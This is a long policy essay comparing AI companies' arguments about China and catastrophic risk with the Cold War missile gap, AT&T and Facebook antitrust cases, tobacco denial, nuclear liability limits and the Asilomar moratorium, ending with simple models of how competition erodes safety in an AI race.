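The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. On 7 November the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, presented a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), to President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council. The committee had begun with a question about protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but the report gives the highest priority to protecting and enlarging America's nuclear forces.

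The committee thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs and might be able by 1959 to destroy America's bombers, then the country's main deterrent, on the ground. It warned that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country failed to act at once. It asked for $44 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. About $19 billion would go to nuclear and other military forces, and $25 billion to air defence, fallout shelters and other protection for civilians. It also wanted to raise the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600.

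The committee admitted it had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do. It wanted better intelligence but did not want to wait for it before buying the weapons.

Eisenhower accepted only part of the committee's programme. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the Pentagon planned to have 130 ICBMs by mid-1963, not the 600 the committee proposed. It expected to spend $2.64 billion above the $38 billion level over two years, while the committee's full programme would have cost $4.7 billion in 1959 alone. But the report soon leaked to the press, and Eisenhower's critics could cite experts he had appointed himself.

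### Forecasts of missiles that nobody had seen

American intelligence agencies issued joint forecasts of Soviet strength. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. They later lowered this figure, but not by nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history, compare the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

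| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies could detect most test flights, so they knew that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, worked, but they could not see whether factories were building it in quantity or crews were installing it. As the tests continued, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. But the missile needed enormous support facilities, and its extremely cold fuel could not stay in it for long. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

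There were signs of this at the time. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 by late August. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range.

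American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, though, so the missiles might have been somewhere else. Howard Stoertz, whose 1968 review appears in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), wrote that analysts did not take a lack of firm evidence to mean a lack of missiles. This was reasonable, but it meant that no number of searches that found nothing could lower the forecast much.

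The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that politicians also compared what the Soviet Union *could* build with what the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates began using estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably build. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearings on the missile gap, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

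### Who gained from high estimates

The Air Force operated the ICBMs and the bombers, and it usually made the highest forecasts. Its 1958 memo on missile goals, *ICBM Force Objectives*, cited the Gaither committee's figure of 600. As fear of the gap grew, the Air Force asked for $464 million to start a programme for a new bomber, the B-70, and the administration allowed $70 million, according to Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*. The Air Force also kept a list of suspected Soviet launch sites that it did not at first share with the other agencies. The committee reviewing the evidence, chaired by an Air Force colonel, had to ask for a written version of the briefing in which the Air Force had made its case.

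Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, took an even more alarming view. In August 1958 he and his former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, went to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier was by then a senior executive at Convair, which was developing America's first ICBM, the Atlas, for the Air Force. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, Convair had kept the project going largely with its own money in the early 1950s, when the government doubted such missiles were practical.

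In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington wrote that the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests but expected the Soviets to have 500 operational missiles within two or three years of their first ten. The United States would make about 100 test flights before it had some 64 Atlas missiles in service. Symington saw that the two CIA figures did not fit together and concluded that the agency had missed dozens of tests. In fact, the forecast of 500 was far too high, a possibility he did not consider.

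Eisenhower was sceptical. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he replied that analysts had made a "great error" about Soviet bombers two years earlier, and that the Soviet Union had built only a small fraction of the number some people had predicted.

By August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963. Dulles expected 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that forecast supported the short-term interests of the individual services. But the Army and Navy's estimate was the closest to the truth, even though they had an interest in a low number.

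Democrats also gained from the missile gap argument. John F. Kennedy told voters in the 1960 presidential campaign that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he became president, because Kennedy received intelligence briefings during the campaign. But the official forecasts were much too high at that point, so he could not have learned from a briefing that the Soviet Union had four launchers.

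None of this proves that the Air Force was lying. In September 1961, when the new evidence had convinced nearly everyone else, it still predicted a faster Soviet build-up than the other agencies. That could be stubborn self-interest or the sincere belief of officers whose job was to prepare for the worst.

### What the satellites found, and the money already committed

Outsiders had almost no way to check the forecasts. The best evidence came from U-2 spy planes, and according to the National Park Service, the administration could not cite it publicly without revealing what American spies could do. Voters therefore heard detailed warnings, which the administration answered only with vague reassurance. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites.

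In August 1960 a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Better satellite pictures in the summer of 1961 let analysts identify launch complexes. On 21 September US intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

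By then Kennedy had expanded the American programme. In his March *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) asked for $650 million in extra spending for the next fiscal year. He wanted 29 submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, up from 19, and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He described the extra capacity as insurance that the country might never need.

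The larger commitment came after the forecasts had collapsed. That autumn, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 operational launchers. The United States had begun the fiscal year with 42 ICBMs and 80 Polaris missiles. McNamara nevertheless recommended a total of 1,887 such missiles by 1967. He put the cost of all long-range nuclear forces, including bombers, at $31.3 billion over five years, on top of $9.3 billion for the year already under way. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles and almost $10 billion more.

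McNamara could defend his figures without a missile gap, arguing that enough weapons had to survive a Soviet attack to strike back and that some uncertainty about future Soviet forces would remain. The United States would have built many missiles anyway, so nobody can say exactly how much the false alarm cost. But the programme did not return to Eisenhower's plans when the gap disappeared.

### AT&T's plea of national security

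AT&T's Bell System included local telephone companies, long-distance lines, the research centre Bell Labs and Western Electric, which made its equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for anticompetitive practices in making and selling telephone equipment. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and then split up the manufacturer.

AT&T was also an important defence contractor. It built missiles, managed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sandia and was about to work on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. According to the History of Computer Communications, AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that losing Western Electric would impair the department's ability to meet critical national security needs. Defence officials then lobbied Stanley Barnes, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to drop the case. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson also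 wrote to the attorney general on AT&T's behalf in 1953. A House antitrust subcommittee later found that AT&T had helped to prepare the letter.

Barnes's department wanted some concession in return, partly to avoid looking soft on monopolies. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. The military's plea was not the only reason for this outcome. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, had also told the Justice Department that it did not favour a separation. In 1959 the House subcommittee called the decree "a blot on the enforcement history of the antitrust laws".

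The Soviet threat was real, and AT&T did contribute to American defence. But the Defense Department needed the company's engineers and factories, which would still have existed if Western Electric had a different owner. Other contractors built missiles without owning a telephone network. A separation might have disrupted urgent work for a few years, which would have been a good reason to delay it or exempt particular projects, but a weaker reason to leave the whole company intact.

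Few people could test the claim, because the defense projects were secret and the officials who knew most about them were AT&T's customers. Antitrust lawyers had little basis for contradicting a defense secretary about what the country needed to defend itself.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. According to the History of Computer Communications, some of the department's staff had resented the 1956 decree for years and saw a chance to win in court what political appointees had conceded privately. The trial began in January 1981, the month Ronald Reagan became president. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger soon urged the department to drop the case, arguing that the military depended on a single, centrally managed telephone network to control its nuclear forces.

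This time the plea failed. William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". His two superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest, so they could not overrule him, and Reagan did not order him to stop. Dropping the case in 1981 would also have meant abandoning a public trial already under way, whereas officials in the 1950s had settled quietly before anyone heard the evidence. Judge Harold Greene strengthened Baxter's position that September by refusing AT&T's request to dismiss the case. Competitors such as MCI had also shown that more than one company could run long-distance lines.

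In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. They had assets of about $115 billion, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage. To address the military's concern, the settlement required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so the Pentagon could coordinate with them even though they no longer had one owner.

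The break-up did not test AT&T's original claim, because the company kept Western Electric. A slightly closer test came in 1993, when AT&T stopped managing Sandia and the laboratory continued under another contractor, Martin Marietta. But the Cold War was over by then, so a difficult handover would have mattered less.

### Facebook and the Chinese platforms

Facebook began to use a similar argument in April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A press photographer took a picture of his notes. Under a heading about breaking up Facebook, the notes described American technology companies as a key national asset and included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Zuckerberg told the senators that Chinese internet companies were a strategic and competitive threat.

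Zuckerberg was more explicit that July in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher. He said that if the United States decided to "clip the wings" of its technology companies, Chinese companies that did not share American values would take their place. That same month, Facebook tried to open a subsidiary in Hangzhou, China, but the authorities there withdrew their approval. Zuckerberg could have believed in a conflict of values and still wanted to do business in China, but he talked about the conflict much more after the Chinese market was closed to him.

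Facebook mainly asked the government not to split off Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In 2019 Zuckerberg also used China to defend Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. He told a House committee that China was moving quickly on a similar idea and that Libra would extend America's financial leadership. Regulators resisted anyway, and the project never launched.

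The Chinese competitor was real. TikTok, owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, grew within a few years into one of Facebook's strongest rivals. Facebook had not been broken up, so its size did not keep TikTok out. Nobody knows whether an independent Instagram would have competed better or worse. With its own managers, it might have had more reason to respond quickly, but it would have lost access to Facebook's money and engineers.

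Congress could check more of Facebook's argument than it could in the earlier cases. Anyone could see which apps people were using, and a House antitrust subcommittee obtained the company's internal documents. When Zuckerberg appeared before the subcommittee in July 2020, he again described China as exporting a different vision of the internet. Members confronted him with emails from 2012 in which he had discussed buying Instagram, then a small start-up in San Francisco, partly to neutralise a potential competitor.

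Several members shared his distrust of China, and one asked the technology executives at the hearing whether the Chinese government stole American technology. But the subcommittee's Democratic majority did not accept this as a reason to protect Facebook. In its October 2020 report, the majority recommended that Congress consider separating dominant platforms' lines of business. Congress passed no such law. In 2021, 12 former national security officials made the argument again, warning that new antitrust bills would help China. *Politico* reported that all 12 had ties to large technology companies.

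The court decided the case against Facebook on whether it had a monopoly, not on whether a break-up would help China. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta, in November 2025. He found that the commission had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, largely because it now competed with YouTube and the Chinese-owned TikTok.

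### How the AI companies' case compares

In each of these cases, people with something to gain supplied much of the evidence. The same is true of AI, where several of the published estimates of America's lead over China come from Anthropic. A government can reduce this problem by making its own measurements. Counting missiles required satellites, but anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. Chip stockpiles, smuggling and unreleased models are much harder to observe, and the debate over export controls depends heavily on them.

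Another difference is that Khrushchev wanted Americans to overestimate him, whereas executives at Chinese AI laboratories openly complain that they do not have enough chips. Washington is therefore less likely to be repeating the exact mistake of 1960. But analysts could still make a subtler version of it, by correctly judging what China could build and wrongly assuming that it has decided to build it.

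AI companies have less dependable allies in government than AT&T had. The Defense Department defended AT&T, but it tried to blacklist Anthropic. AT&T and Facebook wanted the government to leave them as they were, while frontier developers ask for new things, such as power stations, chip controls and permission to coordinate. Congress could demand something in return, as the Justice Department did in 1956 when it made AT&T license its patents to other companies.

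AI developers differ most from these earlier cases in calling their own product a threat to humanity. AT&T and Facebook presented themselves as national assets and their rivals as the danger. The missile makers are a closer parallel, since their product could kill millions, and Kennedy's budget message warned of accidental nuclear war. But Convair did not warn that the Atlas might escape its operators' control, and the Air Force did not give that as a reason to buy more missiles.

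A company that wanted only to exploit fear of a rival would have little reason to add this second warning. It invites the kind of regulation that AT&T and Facebook were trying to avoid, and it gives opponents a reason to demand that the company stop. The warning would also still apply if the rival turned out to be far behind. When the satellites showed that the Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs, the main argument for hurrying disappeared. Proof that China was years behind in AI would similarly weaken the developers' case for speed and remove their main objection to slowing down, but it would not make their own models any easier to control.

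## A dangerous product as an argument: tobacco, nuclear power and recombinant DNA

Other industries and scientists have had to decide what to say about the dangers of their work. American cigarette companies denied in the 1950s that their product was dangerous. In the same decade, companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations admitted that theirs was, and Congress limited what they would have to pay after an accident. In 1974 molecular biologists announced that some of their own experiments might be dangerous and stopped doing them. AI developers have followed the nuclear companies and the biologists in acknowledging danger, and critics say they have reversed the cigarette companies' strategy by emphasizing the danger of their products instead of denying it.

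### Cigarette makers and the call for more research

On 15 December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for the survival of their industry. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In a memo nine days later, the firm called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

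John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, advised the tobacco companies to demand more science rather than fight it. As TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton* explains, he wanted them to create a scientific controversy so that the public would think it was still an open question whether smoking was harmful. Paying for research would also make the companies seem concerned about people's health.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable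 integrity", with a board of independent advisers.

The advertisement was effective partly because scientists still disagreed. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies jointly denied a link that they acknowledged in their own internal documents. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she dated the conspiracy to the Plaza meeting.

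Asking for more research is reasonable when the evidence is weak, as long as some result would change your mind. The cigarette companies' research council spent tens of millions of dollars over forty years without accepting that smoking caused any illness. In a 1969 document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated the aim: "Doubt is our product". The companies could go on selling cigarettes for as long as the scientific argument lasted, so they did not have to win it.

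### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The US government had a legal monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. That year Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an accident could cause more damage than any contractor or insurer could pay for. He called the liability problem "bigger than any that business has ever had to face". Executives thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, but they could not rule one out, and it would bankrupt their companies.

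Insurance companies formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover for each plant. They had never offered another industry more than $15 million, but the reactor companies still wanted more. Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said it would build its reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. In March 1957 McCune warned that General Electric would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois if Congress did not act.

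That month the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of possible accidents at a reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. The experts who were willing to guess put the chance of a major release of radioactive material at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The study acknowledged that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

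The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It required reactor owners to buy private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that insurers would cover. Neither the owners nor the companies that designed, built or supplied the reactor had to pay for damage beyond that $560 million. Victims would get more only if Congress voted the money.

The limit was 8% of the worst-case damage. The committee's staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's sponsors, said he and his colleagues had chosen the figure to avoid frightening the country or Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted no limit on the government's share, so that victims would receive full compensation.

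Representative Chet Holifield, the only committee member to dissent, pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully insure reactors that their makers called safe. He thought the Act would encourage companies to take undue risks with people's lives. The public was taking on a risk that insurers had declined, though their refusal did not prove that reactors were dangerous, because insurers cannot easily price an accident that has never happened.

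The companies may have exaggerated their reluctance. Consolidated Edison told Congress in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay its plans, then changed its position the next year, when the committee was already working on a solution. General Electric is less likely to have been bluffing, since its contracts for civilian reactors allowed it to stop work if it could not get protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the limit on liability. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that industry witnesses had expressed "a categorical unwillingness" to develop nuclear power without it. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary, but he did not think the limit encouraged carelessness, because reactors still needed licences and an accident could bankrupt the owner.

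Refusing to build was a strong threat only because Congress wanted private companies to build the reactors. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build them itself. Gore argued that the country was in "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". AI companies now make a similar argument about China, but Gore used his to justify public ownership. The House rejected the bill.

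In return for its protection, Congress also got conditions that the Atomic Energy Commission disliked but accepted. Anderson added requirements for a permanent committee of safety experts, publication of the committee's reports, and a public hearing on every reactor.

The Act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it and has moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that insurance and compulsory payments from the owners of 95 reactors would now provide up to about $16.3 billion after an accident. The industry's liability is still limited to that amount.

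### The biologists' moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s some of them worried that bacteria carrying it could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In April 1974 a group that included the biochemist Paul Berg agreed to ask all researchers to pause certain experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and any that would make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. The group published its appeal in *Science* and *Nature* that summer, and researchers complied.

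In February 1975, 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They graded experiments by risk. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the most dangerous experiments remained off limits, while others could go ahead once laboratories could suitably contain the organisms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly tied safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities.

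The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, included many of the Asilomar principles in its June 1976 rules. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. Scientists largely policed themselves under an NIH advisory committee. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

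The moratorium was evidence that the researchers' concern was sincere, because it hurt their own interests. They delayed experiments that could have made their careers, and they alarmed people who then wanted much stricter controls. On the day the NIH published its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on banning all such research, including at Harvard and MIT. Some activists and scientists wanted a ban everywhere. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, regretted the moratorium and called it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. By 1977 the controversy left Berg hardly any time for research.

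Later critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. Katja Grace writes in her case study of Asilomar that most of the people who designed its guidelines were scientists. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the conference's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves and win the public's trust by doing so. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) take a more favourable view, treating the first NIH rules as evidence that self-regulation can work.

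These views are compatible. Scientists were probably the best judges of how to contain a bacterium, but that did not entitle them to decide for everyone else whether the research was worth the risk. The good outcome is also weaker evidence for self-regulation than it seems. Because the dangers turned out to be small, the rules never had to stop scientists from doing valuable but clearly hazardous work.

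### AlgorithmWatch's reversed tobacco strategy

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives draw attention to possible future harm. The focus on future harm makes present harm look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

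Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. Until 2023, he writes, policymakers who talked about AI risks meant documented problems such as discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating an AI Act that could have been expensive for AI companies. The pause letter appeared that March and the statement on extinction in May. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

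In an earlier AlgorithmWatch paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why a focus on extinction would suit the companies. They point out that extinction does not threaten anyone's profits in the near term, because the companies keep their profits unless AI proves uncontrollable, in which case profits no longer matter. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to treating them as so large that they outweigh every present concern.

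Kayser-Bril is right that the tobacco and AI industries' public messages are opposites. But cigarette companies denied in public the danger they recognised in private, whereas OpenAI's founders told each other in private that AI was dangerous, years before anyone drafted the AI Act. This counts against the idea that AI leaders invented the danger as a distraction. His timing argument explains why the message spread in 2023 better than it explains where the message came from. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was than that they planned it together, and they could take advantage of the story while believing it.

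The reversal is also less new than he suggests when he writes that even the nuclear industry never tried such a trick and always minimised the risk of catastrophe. Its executives insisted that an accident was very unlikely, but in the 1950s they also stressed how large one could be, to justify their request for protection. AI leaders go further, since some consider a catastrophe fairly likely.

The argument about profits has become weaker since 2025. A government that believes a company's warnings can act on them, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when a Commerce Department order forced it to withdraw two models. A company that only wanted to distract regulators would have chosen a subject less likely to lead to restrictions on its own products.

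### Copyright, labour and children

Companies' responses to present harms are a better test of AlgorithmWatch's thesis, and some companies still use the older strategy. Kayser-Bril notes that in a trial in early 2026 over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. The case was about young people's use of social media, not chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how AI developers treat children. But Google owns YouTube, and Google DeepMind's Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction, so the same corporation can warn about a future danger while disputing the evidence of a present one.

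OpenAI also played down present risks when it lobbied the EU in 2022 for exceptions covering some uses in hiring and teaching. Yet AI leaders speak fairly openly about job losses, as Altman did in the Senate. Job losses harm workers, but they are also what makes the product valuable to employers. Loi and colleagues also worry about the conditions of the workers who train AI, which would remain a problem even if nobody lost a job to it.

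In the copyright dispute, OpenAI cited the race with China as a reason to reject authors' complaints, rather than using doubt or distraction.

Liability explains this conduct better than a general preference for future dangers. Authors and the families of young users can sue now, and a company that admits harming them gives them evidence. Nobody can yet sue over extinction, and a worker whose job disappears usually has no claim against the company that made the software. Cigarette makers had customers with cancer who could sue, so they had a strong reason to deny the danger. Reactor companies had no victims yet, so they could discuss a catastrophe openly while asking Congress to limit future claims.

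This supports part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint, since companies find it easier to talk about extinction than about people they may already have harmed. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether such talk makes the public care less about present harms.

### When admitting a danger leads to restraint

In both cases, the people who made the technology admitted that it might be dangerous. The biologists stopped their experiments before they asked for anything, and they depended on NIH money, which the agency could later withdraw to enforce the rules. The reactor companies would not go ahead without protection, and they had bargaining power because Congress was eager for reactors.

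AI developers are closer to the reactor companies. The American government wants them to succeed, and they depend on private investors, so no public agency can stop their work by cutting off a grant. A law that let the government block dangerous models would give it comparable power, and Amodei has asked for one. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to protect developers from liability if they volunteered for federal testing was more like the Price-Anderson Act. One important difference is that General Electric said it would not build without protection from liability, while AI developers say that somebody will build the technology whatever happens. If they are right, refusing to help them is a less effective way to stop it.

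The history of tobacco is a warning against relying on companies to admit that their products are dangerous. Tobacco companies would have lost customers and lawsuits by telling the truth, and they had no technology that the government urgently wanted. Independent scientists and courts had to establish the danger. They may also have to do so for AI harms that companies have reason to dispute, even if those companies are candid about the risk of extinction.

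Privileges can also outlast the reasons for granting them. The NIH relaxed its restrictions within a few years, with good reason, but the nuclear industry's liability is still limited almost seventy years after Congress granted it a ten-year limit. Anderson won his public hearings because the industry needed the Act and the Atomic Energy Commission would accept conditions to get it. If Congress protects AI developers from lawsuits or antitrust law first and negotiates safety rules later, it will have much less to bargain with.

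## Whether a developer's good intentions justify joining the race

AI developers say that somebody will build the technology whatever they do, so it is better if the builder is careful. Even if a founder who says this is sincere and more careful than the competition, those qualities do not by themselves justify starting a company, because a new competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. The world becomes safer only if the founder's extra care reduces the risk by more than the added hurry increases it.

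### When joining lowers the risk

Joining the race lowers the total risk only if

p × (r_rival − r_us) > d

Suppose a rival will lead if we stay out, and p is the chance that we will lead instead if we join. The chance of catastrophe is r_rival if the rival leads and r_us if we do, and d is the risk that a faster race adds, whoever wins. Staying out therefore carries a risk of r_rival, and joining carries a risk of p × r_us + (1 − p) × r_rival + d. Joining is less risky exactly when p × (r_rival − r_us) > d.

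Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 30% chance of taking its rival's place, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% under the rival and 10% under the developer. Joining the race then reduces the risk by 30% of 10 points, or 3 points, but it also adds risk by making the race faster. If the faster race adds 2 points, the total risk falls from 20% to 19%. If it adds 4, the total rises to 21%, even though the risk under the developer is half the risk under the rival.

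Founders mostly talk about the difference between the two values of r, meaning their own caution and their rivals' lack of it. But that difference is weighted by the chance of winning, while d counts in full. A company can improve its chance of winning by spending more and moving faster, but doing so probably raises d too.

Besides the faster race, d should include the help that a careful company's discoveries can give careless ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Of the four numbers, d is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what rivals would have done if the company had never existed.

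### Four founders who each expect to help

Suppose four newcomers join one incumbent, whose chance of causing a catastrophe is 20%. Only one newcomer is truly safer, at 10%, and the other three are as risky as the incumbent. Each newcomer adds 2 percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race, and all five developers are equally likely to lead. The average risk across the five possible leaders is 18%, and the faster race adds 8 points, so the total risk rises from 20% to 26%.

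Every founder can still think joining is right, because each believes their own company is the safe one and all the others, including earlier newcomers, are at 20%. The table adds the companies one at a time, starting with the one that is actually safer.

| Developers in the race | Gain the newest founder expects, before the 2-point cost | Total risk if only the first newcomer is safer | Total risk if all newcomers are safer |
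|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 points | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.3 points | 20.7% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 23.5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 2 points | 26% | 20% |

The first three founders each expect to save more than the 2 points they add. The fourth expects to break even, and would go ahead with slightly more self-confidence.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that even if all four newcomers are as careful as they think, together they leave the risk where it started. A second founder who trusted the first would have stayed out, since joining raises the risk from 17% to 17.3%. Mistrust between careful people can therefore do harm even when each of them is right about their own company. Anthropic and xAI both grew out of such mistrust. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) lists mistrust among the reasons companies keep building AI they consider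 dangerous, but insists that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it.

Founders are also poor judges of r_us, because people who think a problem is manageable are more likely to start a company to solve it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that some people in 2015 already thought it might be very difficult to give a superintelligence the right aims, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits to a related failing in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. For years he played down colleagues' warnings about the field he had helped to create, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. This is a good reason to prefer an outsider's estimate of r_us to a founder's, though it doesn't prove that any particular founder is wrong.

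### What competition does to careful teams

The inequality holds r_us fixed, but r_us may change once the company is racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this change.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

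Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

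This holds as long as µ is smaller than *en*, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. If µ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The teams in this model are all alike and none wants a disaster, so the danger comes entirely from competition. The "better us than them" argument gives teams a reason for enmity. A founder who believes that a rival's victory would be catastrophic has an enmity *e* close to 1, and in the model such teams take the fewest precautions.

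Risk can also rise when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. With two teams and the same values as before, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. This complicates the case for the 2026 proposals to measure and compare the capabilities of frontier models. Developers need these measurements to enforce a limit, but if there is no limit, they might only learn from them how close their rivals are.

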